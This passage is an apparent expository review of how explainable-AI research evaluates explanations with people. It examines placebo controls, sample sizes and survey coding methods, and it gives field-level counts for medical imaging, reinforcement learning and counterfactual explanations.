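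*How explainable AI affects human performance* classifies 65 of its 68 heatmap studies as experiments, two as interviews and one as a work sample, a term from personnel psychology for a test in which people do part of an actual job. These categories describe the type of study rather than its realism, so more than one of the 68 may have used a real task. Experiments can use real tasks too, as Senoner and colleagues' experiment with radiologists did.

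The same review reports that the user study was the main contribution of 48.1% of the publications. In the other 51.9%, it was an addition to a paper about a new technique. The people who designed these added studies usually also wanted their technique to do well, and had to use most of the paper for other material. The review does not compare the quality of the studies in the two groups.

Chen and Talwalkar argue from their own user studies that realistic tests often produce disappointing results. They report that popular general-purpose explanation methods didn't improve people's performance on the real-world uses that had motivated the methods. In their article on AIhub, a website about AI research, they also describe a more successful experiment on assigning reviewers to scientific papers. They highlighted similar passages in a submitted paper and a reviewer's profile, which didn't explain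 how a model works. Participants did better with these highlights than with an explanation of the model or no explanation. The experiment still simplified the task, and Chen and Talwalkar plan to repeat it in more realistic conditions.

*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) attributes the lack of realism partly to researchers adopting user studies as the gold standard before the field had developed guidelines for them. Many researchers also reuse questionable procedures from earlier papers. The results are hard to compare and may lack ecological validity, the ability to hold outside the study.

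### Baselines and placebo explanations

If a study only compares explanation methods with one another, one will come out best even if none of them helps. Rong and colleagues therefore recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Their table of results from comparisons with such a group cites 49 of the 97 papers. This count is only a rough guide to how common the practice is, because the table isn't exhaustive and some of its entries compare a transparent model with an opaque one.

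The comparisons give mixed results. Eight papers in the table found that explanations made people feel they understood the model better, and three found no clear improvement. When participants had to demonstrate their understanding in a task, eight papers found an improvement and seven found none or a mixed result. Four papers are in both of these groups because they tested several explanations or tasks. The results for trust were split about evenly. These tallies give large and small studies equal weight, and a small study may miss a real effect.

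Positive results are also ambiguous when the comparison group gets no explanations. People may be more satisfied with a system simply because it offers some kind of explanation. Researchers can test this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but has no useful content. For the X-ray classifier, the placebo might be the sentence "The system gave this score because its analysis of the image produced it."

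Suppose three groups rate their satisfaction with the classifier from 1 to 5. The average rating is 3.0 without explanations, 3.7 with placebo explanations and 3.8 with real explanations. A study without the placebo group would report that explanations raised satisfaction by 0.8 points, but 0.7 of those points came from receiving any explanation at all and only 0.1 from the content of the real explanations.

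*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that researchers should compare explanations against a better baseline than no explanation. It cites early evidence that placebo explanations can satisfy users about as much as informative ones, and predicts that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction unless it is obviously false. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had already used a placebo control in a large experiment that tested three common assumptions about interpretability.

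The two recommended controls suit different questions. A hospital deciding whether to add heatmaps to its software needs to know whether radiologists do better with them. A researcher claiming that radiologists benefit from what the heatmaps reveal about the classifier needs a placebo heatmap as the control. Senoner and colleagues compared a classifier's score alone with a score plus a heatmap, which is the right comparison for the hospital but doesn't rule out that any heatmap would have made the radiologists look more carefully.

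Designing a good placebo is harder for images than for text. Researchers often use random explanations, but a random heatmap directs attention to the wrong places. If this makes radiologists less accurate, a real heatmap could outperform the random one without being any better than no heatmap. A study of people's performance should therefore include both random explanations and no explanations as controls.

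Placebos appear to be rare. Rong and colleagues name only five papers that used placebo or random explanations, though they weren't trying to count them. According to the abstract of *Position*, most user studies lack "reproducibility, discussion of limitations, comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations". This could mean that most studies lack each of these, in which case fewer than half have a baseline. It could also mean that most lack at least one, which would be true of nearly any sample simply because placebos are rare, and would not show that baselines are uncommon.

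### What the studies measured

Many studies measure trust or understanding with a questionnaire. Psychologists validate a questionnaire by checking that its questions measure the intended attitude and give consistent results. In Mangold and colleagues' sample, only 4 of the 28 questionnaires on trust and 5 of the 18 on understandability were even partly validated. Some researchers ask a single question, such as whether the participant trusts the system. They then can't separate trust in the system's accuracy from willingness to act on its advice.

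Their sample can't show how often XAI researchers measure trust, though trust was the most common measure of users' feelings in it. The search required every paper to contain "trust", "cognitive load" or "engagement", so it was less likely to find papers that measured only accuracy.

Even a validated questionnaire records only what people report, and Rong and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports differed from their behaviour. Some participants said they trusted a model but didn't follow its suggestions. Chromik and colleagues asked people to rate their understanding of a model and then to apply that understanding, and the ratings consistently fell after people had tried. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a complicated system until they have to use that knowledge. Rong and colleagues recommend measuring both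 attitudes and behaviour.

To check such results, other researchers need the questions, the explanations, the task and the instructions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), another review, found that many user studies have methodological weaknesses and recommended standard reporting guidelines. Reporting is probably worse than some reviews suggest, because they excluded the worst cases. Mangold and colleagues dropped papers that didn't report their measures, and Peters and Carman dropped those that didn't give a sample size.

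### Small samples and broad conclusions

Peters and Carman had two people separately code each of the 220 papers they reviewed. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.90 for every category. Of the 220 papers, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, even though Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or the sample sizes of earlier studies. None of the 27 purely qualitative papers gave a reason, although researchers who ran interviews could also have said that they stopped when new participants no longer raised new points.

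Experimenters usually justify their sample size with a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 didn't report one. According to Rong and colleagues, studies that put each participant in one condition usually have at least about 30 people. With 15 people in each of two groups, a standard test would detect a medium-sized effect (half a standard deviation) only about a quarter of the time. Raising that to the customary target of 80% would require about 64 people per group.

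Peters and Carman accept that a small sample is reasonable for a pilot study that only checks whether some users can follow an explanation, but just 11 of the 220 papers described themselves as preliminary or exploratory.

Peters and Carman also coded whether papers generalised beyond the people studied. "Our participants trusted the system more when it gave reasons" would count as restricted, and "Explanations increase users' trust" as generalised. One broad sentence in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough for a paper to count as generalising, even if the rest of the paper was careful. By this strict standard, 150 papers (68.2%) generalised. Peters and Carman argue that authors have many chances to qualify such a sentence while revising, so leaving it in suggests they mean it. Such sentences could also be a habit of academic writing, and the 68.2% is better read as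 the share of papers with at least one overbroad claim than as the share whose main conclusion is unsupported.

Peters and Carman emphasise that 127 of the 150 generalising papers (84.7%) didn't justify their sample size. Their totals imply that the share was even higher among the other papers, at 67 of 70 (95.7%). Generalising papers were therefore somewhat more likely to justify their sample size, but Peters and Carman found no evidence that broader conclusions in quantitative studies went with more participants.

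Adding participants doesn't make a study's findings more general if they all come from similar places. Peters and Carman's *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, a separate analysis of over 200 user studies, found that most sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. They cite psychological research in which many people from individualist Western countries explained things differently from many people in more collectivist ones. It is largely unknown whether this changes how people respond to a heatmap, so the broad conclusions may be right, but the studies haven't tested them. Most of the more than 30 literature reviews they examined also failed to mention the problem.

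### Why these reviews can't show how common user studies are

All of these reviews excluded papers without user studies, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of XAI papers that test with people. Rong and colleagues had to rely on Nauta and colleagues' figure of about 20% for that share.

The same limitation applies to trends. Peters and Carman found 19 papers with user studies from 2019, 46 from 2020 and 84 from 2021. (They describe the last increase as almost 50%, but it is 83%.) XAI research as a whole was also growing quickly, so these counts don't show how the share of papers with a user study changed.

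Multiplying percentages from different surveys doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many method papers test with experts. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of method papers have a user study, and 48% of the user studies in Mangold and colleagues' sample involve experts. Multiplying the two gives about 11%, but Nauta and colleagues' own data give 5%. The figures differ because the 48% comes from different publications, uses a broader definition of an expert, and includes papers that don't introduce a method. Adding up the samples doesn't work either, because the reviews searched some of the same conferences and databases and probably counted many of the same studies.

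## Counts within single fields: medicine, reinforcement learning and counterfactual explanations

Surveys of a single field can show whether testing with people depends on who the explanations are for. The published counts don't show that tests with people are rarest in medicine, although many of the tests there consist only of an expert's opinion. If recruiting participants were the main obstacle, medicine should have the fewest such tests, because testing a heatmap of a tumour requires radiologists, while almost any adult can judge an explanation of a refused loan.

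### Cancer imaging

The largest medical count comes from Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*. They searched the research databases PubMed and Scopus for papers from 2017 to 2024, and kept 371 studies that used explainable AI on radiological images such as CT scans and mammograms. In 305 of these, the researchers used a separate technique, often Grad-CAM or SHAP, to explain an already trained model.

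| How the researchers validated the explanations | Studies | Share of the 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 178 | 48% |
| Experts or users | 104 | 28% |
| Mixed methods | 74 | 20% |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 | 3% |
| Agreement with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 | 2% |

The rows add up to 374 because the categories overlap slightly. Most of the mixed studies combined expert feedback with another method, so the share of studies in which experts or users assessed the explanations is probably between 38% and 48%.

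This reverses the pattern at machine-learning conferences, where Nauta and colleagues found a quantitative evaluation in 58% of method papers and a user study in 22%. In cancer imaging, at most 84 studies (23%) had a quantitative evaluation, counting all the mixed ones. Fotopoulos and colleagues add that the metrics mostly measured the quality of the model's predictions, not of its explanations. Nauta and colleagues wouldn't have counted such results.

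The reversal probably has several causes. Teams that work on medical images often include clinicians or work near them, and medical readers want to know whether an explanation makes clinical sense. A radiologist can also judge at a glance whether a heatmap covers a tumour. Metrics such as deletion come from machine-learning research, where researchers who propose a new explanation method have to show that it beats older ones. Researchers who add Grad-CAM to a tumour classifier aren't proposing a new explanation method, so they don't have to make that comparison.

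Part of the difference may also come from how the reviewers coded the papers. Fotopoulos and colleagues developed their validation categories as they read, and they noticed that many researchers had evaluated explanations without calling it validation. They had a second reviewer check ten papers from each batch but reported no figure for coder agreement. They also reported that about half the studies had some expert-based validation, but that few included clinicians as active participants. Both can be true if much of the expert validation was very slight, such as a radiologist on the team commenting on a few heatmaps, which Nauta and colleagues might have coded as anecdotal evidence.

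### An expert's approval is not a real-task test

According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, the experts typically judged only whether the explanations looked reasonable, which is a test of plausibility. A radiologist may agree that a heatmap marks the right part of a mammogram when she already knows the diagnosis and the heatmap can no longer affect her decision.

In a real-task test, the radiologist would read unfamiliar mammograms, some with heatmaps and some without, and decide which patients needed a biopsy. The researchers would then compare her decisions with the patients' eventual diagnoses. This kind of test can reveal harm that ratings would miss. For example, the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study overruled the classifier less often when it was wrong if they had heatmaps.

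*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, a survey by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues presented at a workshop in October 2025, makes the same distinction. In a "real" task, a medical professional uses the explanation to help make a decision about a patient's data. In a "proxy" task, the professional only rates the system. The survey found 42 papers from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals had evaluated explanations. Researchers tended to assess one technique without comparing it with anything, and few tested whether their results were statistically significant. Babakov and colleagues think this has led to overly optimistic conclusions about whether the techniques are ready for medical use.

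The 42 papers were 1% of the 4,044 search results, but the results also included papers that weren't about medicine or had no explanation technique to test, so the 1% doesn't measure how often medical papers test their explanation techniques.

### What 82 healthcare studies measured

For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024, the same five that Babakov and colleagues used, and kept 82 user studies. After skimming the full texts, they had 274 papers on healthcare applications that seemed to report an evaluation with users, but on closer reading 84 had no user study and another 39 had one that didn't evaluate the explanations.

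They also excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who assessed breast cancer predictions. Of the 82 remaining studies, 75 (91%) had participants with medical training, including students and residents. Including the 18 excluded papers would lower the share to 75%, so the exclusion makes the use of experts look more common than it is. Practitioners with substantial experience or a specialism took part in 56 studies, and patients or others with personal experience of a condition took part in only 8.

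Having medically trained participants doesn't by itself make a study a test on a real task. The review's table of measures lists 23 studies that measured how well participants did their task with the system, and the text describes one more. Two of these 24 had participants without medical training, so 22 of the 82 studies (27%) measured the task performance of medically trained people. This is the review's closest figure to a count of real-task tests, though some of the tasks may have been simplified.

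In 50 studies, the explanations were meant to support decisions. Only 24 studies measured how well anyone performed, so at least 26 of those 50 did not. More studies measured trust (29) or usefulness (27). Twenty-five measured whether an explanation contained what the participants expected, which is close to plausibility, and only one measured whether it correctly described the model's reasoning.

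The studies were also small, averaging 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only 6 of those 21 acknowledged the sample size as a limitation.

Students and junior doctors are easier to recruit than specialists, but they may respond differently. In one study in the review, the most experienced participants gained the most from explanations, while the performance of the least experienced fell the most. Three other studies that compared experience levels had conflicting results about which group performed better, so the review doesn't support a general rule for adjusting results from students.

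Only 14 of the 82 studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues concern cancer radiology, whereas Fotopoulos and colleagues found at least 104 papers in that field with validation by experts or users. Different search terms and dates may explain some of this sevenfold gap. More than half of the 371 cancer-imaging papers in the Fotopoulos review appeared in 2024, many of them probably after Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had finished searching. But the gap also fits the suspicion that much of the expert validation in cancer imaging was too slight to count as a user study.

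### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a software agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy may be a neural network that people can't read. An explanation could help a developer see why a warehouse robot keeps taking a detour, or help a worker predict where it will go next.

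Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 studies, most of them selected from 520 search results. They criticised the lack of user studies and the prevalence of toy examples. According to Suh and colleagues, 17 of the 25 had no user testing. *Ethical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial introducing the review, reports that Wells and Bednarz also wanted evaluations to include lay people.

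Suh and colleagues cite the 17 papers as evidence of neglect, but the other 8 make up 32% of the sample, a higher share than the 22% at Nauta and colleagues' conferences. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 52%, so the difference could be due to chance. One of the review's themes was collaboration between people and agents, an obvious reason to recruit participants.

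Toy examples limit what even these user studies can show. If the agent moves through a small grid, anyone can learn the task in minutes, so the researchers don't need to find specialists. But the results may not carry over to a warehouse, where a robot faces far more situations and a mistake can injure someone.

No newer count for this field seems to have appeared by October 2026. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, still complain that research on the subject "routinely does not consult humans", but give no figure. They add that researchers who do run user studies often ask participants how confident they feel or how well they understand the agent, which reveals only the participants' opinions. Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring what people can do with an explanation, such as finding a fault in an agent's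 behaviour or working alongside it.

*ACTER* (2024) shows why the choice of participants matters. The researchers developed explanations that show how a different sequence of earlier actions would have prevented a failure. To find out whether these helped people identify and correct failures, they tested them with non-experts. Participants rated the explanations higher than the alternative on every measure of explanation quality, but the researchers suspected that such explanations might not be enough for non-experts to understand an agent in a complex situation. They did not test the explanations with experts who debug policies, leaving that to future work.

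### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, for example "the loan would have been approved if your income were higher". *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers on such explanations, 100 of which presented a method for generating them.

| What the papers reported | Papers | Share |
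|---|---|---|
| A user study of any kind | 36 of 117 | 31% |
| A user study of the paper's own method | 25 of 100 | 25% |
| A user study comparing methods | 7 of 100 | 7% |
| Any comparison, with or without people | 40 of 100 | 40% |

The first row includes studies that tested whether counterfactual explanations help people at all but did not test a particular method. The last row includes papers that compared only variants of their own method.

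The survey's best-known figure is in its abstract, which says only 21% of the 100 methods had undergone user testing, but the main text gives 25 out of 100. The 21% appears to be 25 divided by all 117 papers, 17 of which had no method to test. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) and *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) both repeat the 21% as a share of 100 studies. The 2025 paper also credits Adadi and Berrada with calling the neglect of user studies the field's "original sin", a phrase that Keane and colleagues used in their own survey.

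The low share matters because researchers mostly judge counterfactual explanations by two proxy metrics that need evidence from people. Proximity is how close the changed case is to the original, and sparsity is how few features change. Suppose a loan applicant could reverse a refusal in two ways, and the researchers have put all the features on a comparable scale. The first way changes only income, by 3 units. The second changes income, debt and savings by 1.2 units each. The first is sparser. It is also closer if distance is the sum of the changes:

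first: 3; second: 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 3.6.

But the second is closer if distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

first: √(3²) = 3; second: √(1.2² + 1.2² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.1.

Both measures are standard, but Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which one better matches people's sense of closeness. Even a very close counterfactual can be useless, such as that a two-room house would be worth more if it had 2.312 rooms.

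In experiments by Förster and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with only one, although many researchers assume that sparser explanations, which change fewer features, are better. A method that always changed a single feature would have had the best possible sparsity score, but people would have liked its explanations less.

Keane and colleagues' count is more than five years old, and no later count seems to have replaced it as of October 2026. Individual user studies have continued. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes two experiments by Warren and colleagues with over 330 participants, who predicted more accurately with counterfactual explanations than with causal explanations or none. It also describes a user study by Tominaga and colleagues, in which explanations optimised for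 proximity and sparsity often didn't match users' preferences. These studies support Keane and colleagues' doubts about the metrics, but they don't show how many new methods get tested.

### Applied papers with an "explainable" model

Mainali and Weber reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem and called it explainable. They found that 152 (81%) didn't evaluate the explanations at all. They counted a paper as evaluated if it had even a case study or an automatic fidelity test, so at most 19% tested explanations with people, and probably far fewer did.

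Of the 187 papers, the 49 that also proposed a new explanation method raise the overall rate. Sixteen of them (33%) evaluated the explanations, compared with 19 (14%) of the other 138, which used SHAP, LIME or both. Mainali and Weber searched only Scopus, required each paper to mention SHAP or LIME, and left out papers that weren't open access. One person read the full texts and decided which papers had an evaluation.

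The intended users in this group, and the difficulty of recruiting them, vary with the application. But recruitment can't explain most of the missing evaluations, because researchers can test fidelity without participants. Some researchers may have assumed that SHAP and LIME needed no further testing because others had already studied them, an assumption that Mainali and Weber reject.

### Does the difficulty of recruiting users explain the counts?

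| Field | Typical intended users | Access to them | Papers that tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer imaging, 2017 to 2024 | Radiologists, oncologists | Few and busy, but often colleagues of the researchers | 28% to 48%, mostly opinions |
| Reinforcement learning, to 2021 | Developers, people who work with agents | Developers are close at hand, other users vary | 32% |
| Counterfactual methods, to 2021 | People affected by a decision | Easy when they are lay people | 25% |
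| Applied papers with SHAP or LIME, 2016 to 2022 | Depends on the application | Varies | At most 19% |

The ranking of these fields depends on what the reviewers counted. As they counted, it is almost the opposite of what ease of recruitment would predict. Cancer researchers need the scarcest participants and have the highest share, while only a quarter of the counterfactual methods had a user study, although people who might apply for a loan are easy to find. But if only a third of the expert validations in cancer imaging were substantial enough to be user studies, the share there would fall to between 9% and 16%, below the figure for counterfactual methods.

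Comparisons between papers with similar users are more informative. Radiologists are the natural testers for all kinds of cancer images, but in a subset of their sample, Fotopoulos and colleagues found expert validation in about 61% of ultrasound studies and 62% of mammography studies, compared with 32% for CT and 26% for MRI. Similarly, Anjomshoae and colleagues found a share of 59% for agents and robots, almost twice that in Wells and Bednarz's review of reinforcement learning. The intended users overlap, but Anjomshoae and colleagues drew their papers from a field where user studies are more routine. Researchers' expectations of others in their field therefore seem to matter at least as much as how easily they can find users.

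Recruitment seems to affect study size more clearly. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* mentions user studies with 46, 112 and 135 participants, and Warren and colleagues had over 330. All four studies are larger than the average healthcare study in Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' review, although they are only a few examples and later researchers may be more likely to cite large studies. Counterfactual studies would lose this advantage if they explained medical predictions to doctors. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* describes recruitment as slow and expensive, partly because the participants are often domain experts.

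## Why the counts differ, and whether practice has changed

Shares differ between whole surveys even more than between fields. They range from 0.7% of XAI papers to 59% of papers on agents and robots:

| Survey | Period | Denominator | Who coded | What counted as testing with people | Share | Real-task testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | To 2025, no start date | 18,254 papers from a keyword search | Keywords, then three people for 253 papers | Any experiment in which people tested the explanations | 0.7% | Not counted |
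| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 617 XAI papers at three conferences | A language model | A claimed user study on the benefits of explanations | 11% | Not counted |
| Nunes and Jannach | 1980s to 2016 | 190 papers on techniques and tools | One person | A user study of the explanations | 11% | Not counted |
| Nauta and colleagues | 2014 to 2020 | 312 method papers at twelve conferences | Nine people, who divided up the papers | A user study in the main text | 22% | About 5% |
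| Keane and colleagues | To 2021 | 100 counterfactual methods | People | A user study of the paper's own method | 25% | Not counted |
| Miller and colleagues | 1991 to 2017 | 14 papers from a reading list | People | Data from human behavioural studies | 29% | Not counted |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 2017 to 2024 | 371 cancer-imaging studies | People | Any assessment by experts or users | 28% to 48% | Not counted |
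| Anjomshoae and colleagues | 2008 to 2018 | 62 papers on agents and robots | People | A user study | 59% | Not counted |

The table omits Adadi and Berrada's 5% because nobody has established what it measures. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe their sample as papers from 2023 and 2024, but their results include ICLR 2025.

If we plotted the surveys by publication date, the share of papers that test with people would fall from 22% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2025, then rise to 11% in 2026. Researchers can't have changed their habits that fast, so most of the variation must come from how the surveyors chose and classified papers.

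### One paper under three coding schemes

Suppose a conference paper introduces a new heatmap method for chest X-rays. The authors show three example images and report a deletion score. In the appendix, they describe a study in which 12 computer-science students looked at heatmaps and predicted the classifier's answers. Assume the paper's date and conference qualify it for any of the surveys.

Nauta and colleagues would include the paper as a method paper if its title had a word such as "explaining" or "interpretable". It would not count as having only anecdotal evidence because it reports a deletion score, so the three images wouldn't affect the result. Their catalogue lists this score as "incremental deletion", mainly a test of correctness, though some authors also use it to test completeness or compactness. The coders didn't read appendices, so they would record a quantitative evaluation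 and no user study. If the study with students had been in the main text, the paper would count towards the 22% as a human-grounded study, but not towards the 5%.

How Suh and colleagues count a paper depends on its title and abstract. If the abstract described "interpretable heatmaps for X-ray classifiers" but never mentioned AI or machine learning, the paper wouldn't be among the 18,254, but it would be if the abstract used the phrase "explainable AI". A small study in an appendix probably wouldn't be mentioned in the abstract, so nobody on the team would read the paper, and it would count as having no human evaluation. If the abstract mentioned a "user evaluation", three people would read the paper and presumably score it 1, since their rule set no minimum number of participants and didn't require them to be the intended users.

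Moshkovitz and colleagues would include the paper if its abstract contained a word such as "interpretable" and the language model classified explainability as the paper's main subject. Gemini would then check whether the authors claimed to have run a user study with real humans. It would probably find that claim if it received the appendix, but the researchers don't say whether it received appendices. A sentence in the main text such as "a user study supports this (see appendix)" might also be enough, because the check is for what authors claim.

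| Where the authors mention the students | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues | Moshkovitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the appendix | No | No, unread | Depends on whether Gemini received the appendix |
| Also in one sentence of the main text | Unclear | No, unread | Probably yes |
| In full in the main text, with "user study" in the abstract | Yes | No, unread | Yes |
| In full in the main text, with "user evaluation" in the abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes |

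The students and their task are the same in every row, but the three surveys clearly agree only on the last row. Only Nauta and colleagues had a code that would have recorded the difference if the participants had instead been 12 radiologists diagnosing patients.

### What separates 22% from 0.7%

The figure from Nauta and colleagues is about 30 times the one from Suh and colleagues. Most of that gap probably comes from the denominator and from user studies that the keyword search missed. A simple model shows how the two combine. Let m be the fraction of the 18,254 papers that introduce an explanation method, p the share of those method papers with a user study, and r the search's recall, the fraction of existing user studies that it found. If no other papers have user studies, then

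share found = r × m × p.

If p is 22%, as at Nauta and colleagues' conferences, the search would find 0.7% whenever r × m is about 3%.

Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 user-study papers for *Position*, and these allow a rough check on the recall. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers and met the 0-or-1 criterion, the recall would be at most 128 / 607, or 21%, and at least 3.3% of the 18,254 papers would contain user studies.

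But the two collections come from different searches. Some of the 607 papers may lie outside the 18,254, and others may have studied how people respond to explanations without testing a proposed method. If excluding both groups left only half of the 607, the recall could be at most 42%. The "fewer than 1%" finding could be true only if fewer than 183 papers remained, or about 30% of the 607. Comparing the two lists would show how many remain.

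With a recall of 21%, the model gives 0.7% if m, the share of papers that introduce a method, is about 15%. If p is 11%, the language model's figure, m would have to be about 31%. Neither value of m is implausible for a database that covers every field, since 49 of the 187 applied papers in Mainali and Weber's sample (26%) proposed a new explanation method. The 0.7% is therefore compatible with either of the larger figures, although nobody has measured m.

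Estimates of the literature's size also depend on who searches for it. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, combined a keyword search with manual curation and collected 5,199 papers. Suh and colleagues' total is three and a half times as large, but they searched about two years later in a quickly growing field, so search methods don't explain the whole difference. Their 128 papers would equal 2.5% of Jacovi's total, though some of them probably appeared after he had finished.

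Coding rules have a smaller effect. In cancer imaging, for example, the figure ranges from 28% to 48% depending only on how mixed evaluations are coded. Differences like this could explain why one survey reports 15% and another 30%, but not a thirtyfold gap.

Mistakes in scoring the papers hardly affect the 0.7%. The team read only 237 on-topic papers, so the share would have been 1.3% even if all of them had contained a human evaluation.

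### Did user studies become rarer after 2020?

The 22% and 11% figures are easier to compare because both describe XAI papers at leading conferences. Nauta and colleagues' sample covers 2014 to 2020, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' begins in 2023, so the figures could mean that the share of papers with a user study has halved. Sampling error alone would not explain the gap. If both sets of papers were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 6 to 17 percentage points.

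But the two shares have different denominators. Nauta and colleagues calculated theirs from method papers only, whereas about 23% of the later papers mainly analyse existing methods. On Gemini's coding, at most 14% of the later method papers include a user study, and the share is that high only if all 66 or so papers with a user study introduced a method.

The topics have also changed. Feature importance, which scores how much each input feature mattered, was the most common type of explanation in the earlier sample. Gemini coded only 18% of the later papers as mainly about feature attribution or saliency maps, but 31% as mainly about concepts and 19% as mainly about mechanistic interpretability. A user study is often the wrong test for mechanistic work. If no mechanistic paper had a user study, and these papers were as likely as the others to introduce a method, leaving them out would raise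 the 14% to about 18%.

The earlier sample also covers more kinds of conference. It includes NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and nine others, among them CVPR and ACL. Moshkovitz and colleagues' shares for CVPR and ACL in 2025 were both close to 20%, and together seem to represent 16 of 82 papers. If the true rates at CVPR and ACL were the same as at the three machine-learning conferences, a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in forty.

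Suppose the three machine-learning conferences supplied a third of Nauta and colleagues' papers, and the other nine resemble CVPR and ACL. At the recent rates, that mix would produce a share of

1/3 × 11% + 2/3 × 20% = 17%.

The choice of conferences alone could then explain about half of the gap. But the one-third figure is an assumption, and the other nine conferences may differ from CVPR and ACL.

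The treatment of appendices may have had the opposite effect. Nauta and colleagues missed user studies reported there, so if Gemini read the appendices, counting those studies would raise the 22% and widen the gap. Gemini's mistakes could have made the 11% either too high or too low.

The adjustments for method papers, topics and conferences overlap, and each depends on an unverified assumption, so they can't be added together. They are still large enough that the gap could exist even if comparable papers test with people as often as before, but a real decline is also possible.

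### Trends within a single survey

Trends within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because the coding rules and the conferences stay the same. The share of papers with a user study stayed roughly constant from 2016 to 2020 in Nauta and colleagues' sample, and between the earlier and later conference editions in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample.

But the later comparison spans only one year per conference, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 percentage points to a rise of about 5. A doubling is therefore very unlikely, but a rise from 11% to 15% could have gone unnoticed. Neither survey covers papers from 2021 and 2022, so neither trend would show a drop between the two periods.

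### A possible rise in faithfulness tests

Tests of faithfulness may have become more common. Nauta and colleagues' catalogue of automatic methods cites 64 different papers, or 18% of the 361 they reviewed, for tests of correctness, their name for faithfulness. Gemini identified a claimed experiment on faithfulness in 56% of the later papers.

Part of this difference comes from terminology, because Nauta and colleagues classified fidelity tests as tests of completeness even when authors presented them as tests of faithfulness. Adding the papers cited for fidelity and two similar tests brings the total to 93, or 26%, which is still less than half of 56%.

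The remaining gap is about 30 percentage points, much larger than the gap for user studies. Random errors by Gemini wouldn't explain it, since correcting for a 12% error rate in each direction would raise the 56% only to about 58%. The conferences might explain some of it, but Gemini's counts gave similar shares at CVPR (62%) and ACL (55%).

A real increase in faithfulness testing is therefore plausible, and it would fit the slight rise in quantitative evaluation that Nauta and colleagues observed up to 2020. But part of the apparent increase may come from wider use of the word "faithfulness". An author in 2016 might have reported a deletion score without calling it a faithfulness test, and an author in 2024 might use the term for a comparison with human annotations. To find out, someone would have to code papers from both periods by what their tests measure.

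### Updates to Nauta and colleagues' dataset

Nauta and colleagues' public database could in principle have extended their count. Qazi, Bhutto and colleagues built its website as a student project that Nauta supervised, and they describe it in *DMB Interactive Literature Website* (2022). Visitors can browse the 312 method papers and submit new ones through a form. A submission enters the database once three people approve it.

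But the form has no field for how the authors evaluated their explanations. It records the type of data, explanation, task, problem, model and explanation method, and details such as the venue and year. New entries therefore can't update the 22%. The site's maintainers could add a field for evaluation by editing seven source files, but someone would also have to code the new papers and add the missing codes for the old ones.

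There may be few additions to code. When Ecosyste.ms checked the site's source code for its catalogue in February 2024, the last change dated from November 2023 (*Collection of Explainable AI Methods*). Voluntary submissions would also be a poor basis for a trend, because researchers may submit mostly their own papers, and those who care about evaluation might be more likely to submit.

### What a valid trend would need

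Measuring a trend reliably requires the same conferences and the same coding scheme in every period. Finding papers consistently is harder. According to Jacovi, the XAI literature is scattered across terms and venues, but researchers have recently converged on shared keywords, which makes automatic searches more reliable. The same search could therefore find a larger fraction of recent papers than of older ones. If papers with unusual terminology include tests with people more or less often than the rest, the measured share of papers with such tests would change over time even if practice hadn't. Screening every paper at a few conferences, with a language model for the first pass, would avoid this problem.

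The coder doesn't have to be perfect. With the standard correction for misclassification, a change in the true share appears in the coded share as

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change,

provided that the coder's error rates stay constant. A language model with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 95% would report a fall of 10 points as one of about 8 points. This understates the size of the change but gets its direction right.

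A change in the model's error rates can create a false trend. Suppose 15% of papers in each period have a user study of explanations, but the model's specificity drops from 99% to 95% because more of the recent papers have people rate generated text, which the model miscodes as such a study. The coded share would rise by about 3 points even though the true share had not changed. The researchers would therefore have to check a sample of the model's answers by hand in each period.

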